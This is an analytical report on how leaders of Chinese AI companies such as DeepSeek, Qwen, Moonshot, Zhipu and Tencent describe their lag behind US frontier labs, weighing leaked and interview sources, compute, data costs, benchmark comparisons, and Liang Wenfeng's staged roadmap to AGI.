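# How Chinese AI developers perceive and respond to US frontier labs

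## The companies, their leaders and the record of what they have said

Several Chinese companies train general-purpose AI models like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Since 2023, some of their leaders have talked about the American companies in interviews, at a summit in Beijing, on earnings calls and, in one case, in a closed meeting whose transcript leaked. These remarks are fewer than the volume of commentary suggests, and some survive only in unconfirmed wording. Outside commentators often treat them as evidence of a race between the two countries.

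### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng, who studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded both. High-Flyer invested in a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021. The journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that in May 2023 the fund named a separate company, DeepSeek, to build large AI models. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, when its first external round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). The investors included Liang himself (20 billion yuan), DeepSeek's competitor Tencent (10 billion) and a Chinese state AI investment fund (1 billion).

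Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it and was its chief executive in January 2026. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, came out of research at Tsinghua University in 2019. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua and was the company's chief scientist in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes Zhipu as a newly listed company that focuses on state customers.

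Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, led Qwen's technical work until March 2026. Headlines on the Chinese technology site DoNews, filed under *林俊旸* (Lin's name in Chinese), date his exit to 4 March. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), responded that the company would stick to its open-source strategy. In August Lin announced a new company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reports that its backers include Tencent, two venture capital firms and a state fund. *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* (Osawa) cites two employees who name Dayiheng Liu as the new head of Qwen's language models.

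Zhou Hao, who previously worked at Meta and Google DeepMind, runs Qwen's post-training, the stage that refines how a model reasons and follows instructions. When an online publisher claimed in November 2026 that Zhou had left, the Qwen team denied it and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Wu was still chief executive that month, when he spoke on an earnings call covered in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Commentators still quote Lin's remarks from January 2026 as Qwen's view, although Lin left two months after making them.

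Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, hired its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI. He worked there on Operator and Deep Research, early products in which a model carries out a task for the user. He joined Tencent in December 2025, taking charge of AI infrastructure and language models and reporting directly to the company's president, according to a profile by the Chinese column 零态LT (2026), *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*. He still held the post in late November 2026, when Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reported on his team's plans. Tencent's models are called Hunyuan, or Hy for short.

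The remaining three are ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot; Baidu, the search company that makes the Ernie models; and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up founded by Yan Junjie.

### Terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The main US frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, though companies define it differently.

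*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. *Export controls* are government limits on the sale or supply of technology. In this report, the term refers mainly to US limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips.

A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The training data and code may stay private. Chinese company leaders usually call this "open source", and this report keeps their term in quotations. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model for a fee. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. *Continual learning* is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Liang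 calls it the next step towards AGI.

*Race framing* needs a stricter definition than the others because headlines use the word "race" whether or not the speaker did. When Yao spoke at a Tencent Cloud industry summit in June 2026, the South China Morning Post headlined its report *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026). Only "long-term game" is in quotation marks, not "race".

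A speaker uses race framing in the full sense when four parts are present:

- A named rival: a particular company or country, as opposed to competition in general.
- A finish line: some event, such as the first AGI, after which the contest is over.
- A decisive prize: whoever gets there first gains an advantage that the others cannot make up later.
- A need to hurry that follows from the other three.

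These four parts can occur separately. Carmakers compare themselves with named rivals every quarter, and nobody expects the car market to end. A laboratory can make AGI its goal and not care who builds it first. The distinction matters because commercial rivalry alone can tempt a company to cut corners on safety, but the temptation is much stronger for someone who believes that second place is worth nothing.

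### The Waves interviews and the AGI-Next transcript

Liang rarely speaks in public. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists little besides two interviews and a 2019 keynote on quantitative investment, four years before DeepSeek existed. He gave both interviews to Waves (暗涌), an outlet of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr, and Yu Lili wrote them up in May 2023 and July 2024. They are the strongest evidence of what Liang thinks, because he spoke on the record and Waves published them as questions and answers.

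The interviews with Liang have limits as sources. Yu introduces him as a technological idealist, and the tone is admiring. The English translations are also inconsistent. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the 2024 interview, has the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark crediting DeepSeek with hiring "unfathomable geniuses" in the introduction and "inscrutable wizards" in a later question, although the Chinese article uses the same phrase in both places. An argument that depends on one English word of Liang's is therefore weak. His statements can also become outdated. In 2024 he told Waves that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, because money had never been the problem, but two years later he was asking investors for it.

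The AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, gives a wider view. Tang, Yang, Lin and Yao gave keynotes, and a panel followed, which Yao joined remotely. DeepSeek did not attend, and only four of the eight companies gave keynotes. The speakers knew they had an audience. A Chinese social media account, Cyber Zen Heart, put a transcript online, but most English readers know the event through ChinaTalk's translation, which cuts a 40-page Chinese document by half and reduces Yang's technical talk to a short summary. The translation prints the other remarks it keeps in full paragraphs, so readers can usually see the context. If a speaker, especially Yang, appears to have no view on a subject, the editors may have cut the relevant remarks.

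### The leaked investor meeting

On 20 May 2026 Liang talked to investors for 3 hours and 44 minutes. The longest and least reliable text is a 42-page PDF that purports to be the transcript of that talk, which spread across the Chinese internet in late July. According to a note in the PDF, speech-recognition software transcribed an audio file, an AI system tidied the text, and nobody marked who was speaking, so an investor's question could be mistaken for Liang's opinion. The note adds that some names and numbers may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, Yao Yun (姚赟, 2026) reports searching for that recording inside and outside China and finding neither the audio nor any public confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek.

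Some evidence suggests that the document is genuine. Li Lei and Wen Menghua, reporters at the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, obtained the transcript and checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and called the content authentic. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions. Yao Yun also points to a Bloomberg Law report from 22 May, two months before the leak. Its unnamed sources described Liang restating his commitment to open source and AGI at an investor meeting, which matches the PDF.

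Liang suspended DeepSeek's next funding round in late July, partly out of frustration at the online reports about his comments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg article that Fortune (2026) carried. His reaction also suggests that the leak was real, though he might have been just as angry if his words had been garbled. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, noted that DeepSeek had still not officially confirmed it.

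The meeting probably happened, and the different versions probably convey the general sense of what Liang said. Individual figures and striking phrases are much less reliable, especially when they appear in only one version.

Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors circulate in many versions. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere published 52 remarks from several sources in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), warning that some wording might differ from the original. The collection appeared just as the PDF was spreading, so it is unclear whether the two are independent. Sinocism's English text is a translation by the AI model Claude, revised by an editor, of a Chinese text that had already been lightly edited. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, printed only selected answers and described parts of the document as sensitive.

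The English versions also contradict each other. One gives sums for DeepSeek's fundraising that are ten times too large, probably because of an error in converting the Chinese unit *yi*, which equals 100 million. The round raised 500 *yi*, or 50 billion yuan. In a more serious error, Liang appears to recommend "not open-sourcing" in one English passage. The "not" is almost certainly a mistake, because everything around it argues for openness. In the parallel passage in elsewhere's collection, he describes restraint as a strategy of giving some things up to gain others, and open source as a way of giving up profit. In the extracts in 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he also promises to open-source even the strongest model.

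Company announcements and earnings calls raise no such doubts about authorship, but they are selective in another way. In November, Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model as one of the world's leading open-source models. On Alibaba's earnings call the same month, Wu placed the newest Qwen model among the global leaders in coding and agent tasks, according to the text printed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). Both statements are promotional, and an executive would not volunteer in either setting how far the company trails OpenAI.

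### How the audience shapes a statement

Yao Shunyu's emphasis changed with his audience. He told researchers at AGI-Next that China may lack "enough people willing to break new paradigms". Five months later, speaking to Tencent's cloud customers, he dismissed worries that the company was late and assured them that, as Deng reported, new opportunities would inevitably emerge beyond ChatGPT and Claude Code. The two statements are compatible, but either one alone gives a lopsided idea of what he thinks.

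In the leaked meeting, Liang said that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* advises against taking this literally and reads it as probably meant to reassure investors that DeepSeek would manage its finances soundly. Liang had spoken very differently in 2023, when he told Waves that he probably could not find a commercial reason for basic research if he had to.

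But he was hiring in 2023. He told Yu that DeepSeek still needed more people, that passion and solid basic skills mattered more than experience, and that China had many suitable candidates. In the 2024 interview he accepted that the field's 50 best people might all work abroad, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps develop people that good itself. This is a judgement about the US lead in talent, but it would also appeal to a new graduate choosing between a job in Hangzhou and one in California. The text doesn't show whether he meant it as an assessment, as recruitment, or as both.

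Foreign customers tend to hear about value for money. On 21 November 2026 Yao and the Hunyuan team answered questions from developers around the world on Reddit. One asked why Tencent had stopped at about 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Kimi were heading for 3 to 5 trillion. Huang Wanyin (黄婉银, 2026) reported in *“像赌一把全押”！腾讯姚顺雨团队深夜问答* that the team replied that its last two models had shown that smaller models can beat larger ones and cost less. The team also said it planned to train larger models.

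The Chinese state is harder to isolate as an audience, since it is also a customer, a regulator and a shareholder. In January 2025 Liang attended a government symposium to give his opinion on policy, and state television showed him among officials, academics and the heads of state-owned conglomerates. Reuters treated the invitation as a sign of his standing in a report that Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. ChinaTalk finds traces of that role in the leaked meeting, where Liang uses phrases such as "historic mission" when discussing China's dependence on foreign chips. He may well mean them, but they are also wise things for a founder in his position to say when a state fund is among the investors in the round.

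### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | High-Flyer names its AI company DeepSeek; Waves publishes its first interview with Liang |
| August 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen team begins to release open models, by Lin's account at AGI-Next |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V2 model; larger Chinese companies cut their prices |
| July 2024 | Waves publishes its second interview with Liang |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model; Liang attends the government symposium |
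| July 2025 | Zhipu releases GLM-4.5 |
| December 2025 | Yao joins Tencent |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang, Yang, Lin and Yao speak at AGI-Next |
| 4 March 2026 | Lin announces his exit from the Qwen team |
| 20 May 2026 | Liang speaks to investors |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek closes its first external funding round |
| Late July 2026 | The transcript spreads online; Liang suspends the next round |
| 12 August 2026 | Lin announces Pragmatik Labs |
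| 4 November 2026 | Tencent releases Hy4 |
| 19 November 2026 | Wu tells investors that Qwen is training its next model on Alibaba's own chips |

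## How far behind they say they are, and why

Most Chinese AI leaders who have discussed the gap with the United States accept that the best American models are ahead of theirs. Their estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some count how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's abilities. Liang also compares what models achieve for the same money. At AGI-Next, the moderator asked for the probability that a Chinese company would lead the field within a few years. A company could be a year behind, offer better value and still have a poor chance of ever leading.

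### Months behind

In one passage of the leaked investor meeting, Liang puts the gap with America at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and sums up by saying "two years behind". He adds that DeepSeek reached that point with one-twentieth of America's compute. Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* reproduces in English the text that the news outlet Tencent Tech published.

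As Wu points out, these figures contradict each other, and nobody can use them to tell when China will catch up. Journalists reported them selectively. 凤凰网 gave 12 to 18 months, and *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Levi Li, 2026) gave 6 to 18. Neither range includes the two-year figure. Speech-recognition software may have garbled the passage, or Liang may have been thinking aloud. The passage supports only a rough estimate of a year, perhaps more.

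Liang also named a target of cutting the delay to six months, or even three, while using "a fraction" of US compute. Wu takes "a fraction" to mean a larger share than one-twentieth, although in English the phrase sounds like doing more with less. If Wu is right, Liang was asking for more chips as well as promising a smaller gap, which makes sense in a meeting about raising money.

DeepSeek's researchers have described the gap differently in their technical reports. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), they wrote that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". The open models they cited came from MiniMax, Moonshot, Qwen and Zhipu, and the closed ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so in practice they were comparing China with the United States, although they formally compared ways of releasing a model.

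The same report claims that a version of V3.2 with extra computing time matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning and reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google had released that model on 18 November 2025, so on this measure DeepSeek was only weeks behind. The researchers saw the widening gap in more complex work, especially in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A model that excels at contest problems can still lose track of its instructions during a long task.

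*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts DeepSeek's lag behind US frontier labs at "approximately 3 to 6 months", but only for reasoning, where V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge, but beat it on academic tests with very long documents. On agent tasks, V4 was slightly worse than the best closed models, and in DeepSeek's internal tests it approached Claude Opus 4.5.

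Liang's spoken figures for the gap, from the same year, are mostly at least twice as long. He may have meant overall ability, or the much larger models he believed American companies were training. The V4 researchers could only test models available to them.

In his AGI-Next keynote, Tang described the good results of Zhipu's own open model, GLM-4.5. He then warned that people might feel China had overtaken America when the gap "might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation. American companies keep most of their models closed, he said, while Chinese developers were enjoying themselves in the open-source world. A ranking of open models therefore overstates China's position because it leaves out the strongest competitors. Geopolitechs has a milder version, in which the gap "may not have narrowed", but in both versions Tang rejects the idea that China's success with open models proves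 it has caught up.

### Quality for the same money

Liang told investors that comparing two models is meaningful only at the same cost, just as a buyer compares cars in the same price range. In the long run he expected companies to differ only in cost, timing and user experience, and he ranked cost first. He thought China might have a lasting advantage in cost and product design. In The Low Down's translation, he said that American labs never learn to economise because they do not have to.

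Two years earlier, in the 2024 Waves interview translated by MR Online, he had estimated that China's best models needed twice the computing power and twice the data of the world's best to get the same result. He counted this as four times the resources in total. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns training and the later one mostly concerns the cost of the finished service.

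In the extracts from the investor meeting that 李 and 温 published, Liang also calls OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the most efficient companies and says they have probably burned the least money. This remark is harder to explain. Either he was using "efficient" in another sense or the transcript is wrong.

Some outside evidence supports his view of costs. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) noted that K3 cost significantly less per task than the two American models ranked just above it.

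But comparing models at equal cost suits a follower best, because it leaves out the expensive models that only the leader can offer. Yao explained to the AGI-Next panel why some customers would not accept that comparison, using the example of a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine of them right and a weaker one gets five, so somebody has to find and fix the five failures. He concluded that the gap between the best model and the rest would keep widening in business software, because companies will pay extra for the best.

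### The chance of leading

Li Guangmi, the moderator, ended the AGI-Next panel by asking how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to happen first.

Yao, who answered first, gave no number but thought the probability was "actually quite high" and called himself fairly optimistic. Geopolitechs translates his answer as "highly likely".

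Lin called it a dangerous question and said speakers at such an event were not supposed to pour cold water on everything. He talked about compute and attitudes to risk, and gave a figure only when Li pressed him: "I think it's 20%." He added that 20% was "already very optimistic", given the history. Much of the press later reported his estimate as "less than 20%". Both English translations say 20%, though his comment suggests he saw it as the upper end of what was reasonable.

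The other two panellists gave no probability. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recalled that China had caught up quickly after the internet began in America. He was more hopeful about consumer products than business software. Tang acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs, and placed his hopes in younger researchers, a better business environment and persistence.

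Lin and Yao agree about many of the obstacles. Both mentioned compute, and both thought people in China prefer safe projects. They differ over how far fast copying can take a company. Yao argued that once someone discovers a method, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often improve on it, as they did in manufacturing and electric cars. That could be enough to lead if AI methods stop changing so quickly, because a follower would have time to catch up and then win on engineering. But if new methods keep arriving, the follower would have to start again each time. Yao seemed aware of this problem, because when Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, he named OpenAI.

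Liang's predictions about who will lead the field are about American companies. He told investors that Anthropic's advantage would soon disappear and that OpenAI and Google would keep overtaking each other. He instead cast China as the largest and cheapest producer of AI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also concludes that he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now.

According to Geopolitechs, Lin said he would be satisfied without being the best in the world as long as Qwen's models solved real problems.

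### Compute

Chinese AI leaders most often attribute their lag to a lack of compute. Lin estimated at AGI-Next that total US compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. He was just as concerned about how companies use it. He said OpenAI and others put a huge share into research for the next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute. The gap in research compute can therefore be wider than the gap in total compute. If an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese company and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth, the American lab has 50 times as much compute for research.

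Liang went further, telling investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He added that every visible difference, including those in talent, models and applications, came from the difference in compute.

He illustrated this with model size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which largely determines the running cost. In 李 and 温's extracts, Liang says the largest current model activates about 800 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese ones activate only tens of billions. He said training a model as large as the American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its funding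 round. American labs rarely publish such figures, so the 800 billion is probably a guess, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro activates 49 billion, about one-sixteenth as many, which is close to his figure of one-twentieth for compute.

He explains the talent gap in the same way. In extracts published by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026), he says that researchers who stay learn less than those who go abroad because they have fewer chips and so run fewer experiments, not because they are less clever. This is plausible, since people learn to train large models through practice.

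A rough calculation can test whether compute is enough to explain the delay. Li Guangmi said on the panel that leading companies increase their compute about tenfold every year. If so, a company with one-twentieth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 16 months earlier. For a gap of 10 to 100 times, which is Lin's range, the delay would be one to two years. If compute grows by less than tenfold a year, the delays would be longer.

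Liang's figure of 12 to 18 months fits this closely. However, the research group Epoch AI found an average delay of only seven months, so Chinese companies seem to be closer than their compute alone would predict. Better engineering and the advantage of using approaches that others have already explored probably explain part of that. Some American companies and officials offer a less flattering explanation, distillation, which a later section examines.

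Some of the shortage also comes from decisions made within China. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were training general models, while America concentrated its resources in about three. Merging those efforts would give each remaining company more compute without additional chips. Lin said that in 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still use the same basic architecture, the Transformer, in three years, because developing a new chip takes that long. He wouldn't commit to an answer. The architecture stayed the same, and he now regrets not pushing the designers harder.

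DeepSeek's researchers also found an allocation problem, writing in the V3.2 report that developers of open models had put too little compute into post-training. For V3.2, they raised post-training compute to more than 10% of the cost of the initial training. Any company can make that choice, although it is easier with a large budget. The report's conclusion still attributes part of the remaining gap to less computation in training overall.

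Liang's strongest claim, that every difference comes down to compute, is therefore too broad. Wu objects that more chips would neither help a legal AI find the right evidence nor persuade a doctor to rely on a result. Liang also had a reason to simplify. He was speaking to people whose money would pay for chips, and it is easier to raise money to fix a shortage of chips than a shortage of ideas.

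### Expensive data

Liang himself gave investors another cause, the cost of data labelling, in which people write, grade or correct examples to improve a model. Advanced work requires specialists, who Liang said cost as much in China as in America. DeepSeek could not afford to buy labels on the American scale, so it began with the cheaper kinds and used its own staff. According to The Low Down, Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

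That is a very unusual use of some of China's most sought-after researchers. It also shows how a shortage of money or labelled data can affect research unrelated to chips.

Later in the same session, though, he told another investor that the bottleneck was time and had little to do with capital. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese companies had taken this work seriously for only about half a year. He expected the Chinese companies to have the problem fairly well under control within a year, by about May 2027.

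DeepSeek's next results suggest that this is realistic, at least for programming. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a score of 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous Flash model scored 54.4%, almost 20 points lower. Better labels may have contributed to the improvement, although computers can also check much of the work in programming. For V3.2, DeepSeek had already generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts automatically.

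Large companies can also get training data from their own employees. Yao told the AGI-Next panel that Tencent could learn from the real development and debugging work of its thousands of engineers, which he considered far more valuable than artificial examples. Start-ups often have to buy their data from outside, so the cost of labelling explains the gap better for DeepSeek or Moonshot than for Tencent or Alibaba.

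### Risk and originality

Yao put more weight on attitudes than on hardware. He said at AGI-Next that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Training a large model is very hard, but once others had done it, Chinese teams were confident they could work it out within months. Fewer people work on long-term memory and continual learning, because nobody knows whether any approach will work.

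The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, supports the claim about speed. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 about four months later, in January 2025.

The claim that Chinese labs avoid risky ideas is harder to support. At the same summit, Yang Zhilin said Moonshot had doubled the amount its models learn from a given quantity of text, and he presented a new design that handles long tasks 6 to 10 times faster. DeepSeek has repeatedly redesigned the part of its models that processes long documents. This work is original research, but it makes an existing type of model cheaper or better, which is what Yao said Chinese teams were good at. A new type of model would be stronger evidence against his claim.

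Continual learning may test how much the gap depends on chips. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was working on it and that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. He compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into, and said it depends more on ideas than on chips.

That comparison weakens Lin's argument that American labs had an advantage because they could use so much compute to develop the next generation of methods. If Liang is right that the early search for new methods needs few chips, Chinese labs cannot blame a lack of chips for leaving that search to others. Chips may still matter later, when a lab tests whether a promising idea works in a very large model.

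Yao did not think the cautious attitude was permanent. He blamed the economic and business environment as well as culture, and noted that OpenAI had started earlier. Lin remembered that rich Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and doubted that rich Chinese people would have done the same. But he found his youngest colleagues more willing to take risks, and Tang said much the same about their generation.

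Liang said in his 2024 interview that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that "the real gap is the difference between imitation and originality". Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, quotes him as saying that investors and large companies had thought the gap too wide and advised everyone to stick to applications. Sun interprets Liang as believing that China's technology companies lacked confidence rather than capital.

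By May 2026 he was telling investors almost the opposite. He may have changed his mind because he thought DeepSeek's success had settled the question of confidence, or because the largest models had become much more expensive. He had also made his earlier remarks to a different audience, the readers of an interview, who included possible recruits.

The available evidence fits both of his explanations. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier without taking the lead, as one would expect whether their developers were good imitators or original researchers with too few chips. It would be possible to tell which if a Chinese company had as much compute as OpenAI. If it still trailed after a few years, a lack of compute could not be the whole reason. According to Lin and Liang, no Chinese company has that much compute yet.

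### Kimi K3 and the outside measures

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eight weeks after Liang spoke to investors. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). It did so well on some tests that commentators began to ask whether Chinese models were still behind US ones.

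The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The news site The Decoder contrasted K3's first place in web programming with its weak result on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, July 2026 | 57, third place | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead |
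| Code Arena: Frontend (people's preferences) | 1,679, first place | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% for some OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 | Fable 5 not beaten on 23 |

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, quotes him as writing that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

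Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, where it would perform about as well as one would expect from a model of its size. Yao had similarly complained that Chinese labs in general paid too much attention to rankings. He pointed out that Claude was not always first in programming tests, although everyone knew how useful it was.

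Other Chinese companies have made comparable claims since K3. According to NDTV, Alibaba described its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 Max Preview as second only to Fable 5. In September, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that V4.1-Flash was "substantially closing the gap" with the best closed models on agent tasks. DeepSeek sounded more confident than it had in the V3.2 report nine months earlier, but it still acknowledged a gap.

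### A worked estimate

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on a single scale. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Before K3, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Mowshowitz reported that K3's preliminary, unofficial score lay "exactly on the Chinese trend line".

To express a model's score as a delay, one finds the date on which an American model first scored as high. For K3, the trend gives an approximate score:

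1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on the pace of progress.
2. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI found. In the 240 days up to K3's release it would have risen by about 9 points, to 163.
3. A Chinese model with the average delay of seven months would be about 8 points lower, at 155.
4. The closest earlier American score is that of Gemini 3 Pro, so K3 was nearly eight months behind.

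This estimate cannot confirm the seven-month average, because step 3 assumes it. But it identifies the American model that K3 should resemble if Mowshowitz's report is right, and it shows how much small differences in score affect the answer. At 14 points a year, one point represents 26 days of progress. Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, or about six months.

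The choice of index matters even more, and it led to different results for the same model in the same month. On the Artificial Analysis index, the only models above K3 were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. The same method measures K3's delay from the earlier of those two releases, which gives the "couple of weeks" in the Chamber of Commerce's headline. Any index also averages very different abilities. K3 was ahead in web programming but scored less than half as much as the best American models on the hardest mathematics.

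Comparing release dates understates the American lead. RANE noted that the July rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. If a lab uses a model internally for months before outsiders can test it, the true delay is that much longer than the measured one. Tang's warning was about closed models that are still on sale, and it applies more strongly to unreleased ones.

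Tang could be right that the gap in ability is widening even if Chinese companies are no further behind in time. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before. A seven-month delay now corresponds to about 8 points, compared with 4 or 5 at the earlier rate.

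## What they mean by AGI and why they pursue it

How much a seven-month delay matters depends on what a company is trying to build. In the leaked investor meeting, Liang described AI development as a staircase. In the extracts that 李 and 温 published, the steps are chain of thought, agents, continual learning, a model that develops its own successor, and finally robots. Other Chinese AI leaders also name AGI as a goal, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, and a few prefer to talk about products.

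### Liang's five steps

Liang called chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the step of 2025 and said it had raised how intelligent models can become. Models that use it still confidently state falsehoods. According to The Low Down, Liang told an investor that better post-training could solve this, but he regarded it as a product problem and not a priority.

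The step for 2026 is agents, which widen the range of things a model can do. Liang wanted DeepSeek to build a general agent, starting with programming and leaving specialised agents for finance or medicine until later. At AGI-Next, Tang said that when users asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 to write a version of Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which a computer can check the model's work, and trained the model in them. This helps with programming, but other kinds of work need their own environments and data. Liang complained to investors that building general intelligence by hand in this way was tiring and achieved little for the effort.

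Continual learning is supposed to remove much of that labour. A human employee knows a customer's software better after a month, while today's agents can only reread their notes. Liang said this is what limits agents, and that a model would need to learn continually to deserve to be called "next generation". When an investor asked for a timetable, he didn't give one, saying that learning was a problem that might have many solutions, not a single technology.

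Other speakers at AGI-Next explained why continual learning is hard. Lin said that his team's attempts to give models a memory had been disappointing because the model merely recalled past events, and that using someone's name in every reply does not make it seem clever. Yao thought the field hadn't settled what success would look like. In ChinaTalk's translation, he asks whether people would accept a profitable trading system as proof that a model had taught itself, or only the solution to a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve. Until researchers agree on a test, outsiders would struggle to check a company's claim to have solved continual learning.

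Liang calls the fourth step a "singularity" (奇点). He expects a model that can learn continually to be able to do everything people can, including AI research, so it could develop the next version of itself. Liang's roadmap separates continual learning from this kind of self-improvement, though one investor treated them as the same thing. The distinction is right, because a model might learn how a company organizes its files without being able to design a better model. By Liang's account, AI was already very useful to DeepSeek's researchers in May 2026 but could not yet work without them.

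Liang puts robots last. He reasoned that ordinary people do not need a computer for most of what they do in a day, so AI must enter the physical world to do housework or look after the elderly. He hopes that robots will then help design better robots.

Much of China's robotics industry is not waiting for the earlier steps in Liang's order. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, counted more than 200 robotics firms at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. They judged that Chinese hardware was strong and that the software controlling movement was the constraint. This gives Liang's order some support, because better general AI might improve that software. But robots also need experience of handling objects, and Liang did not explain where that would come from when he answered the investor's question about robots.

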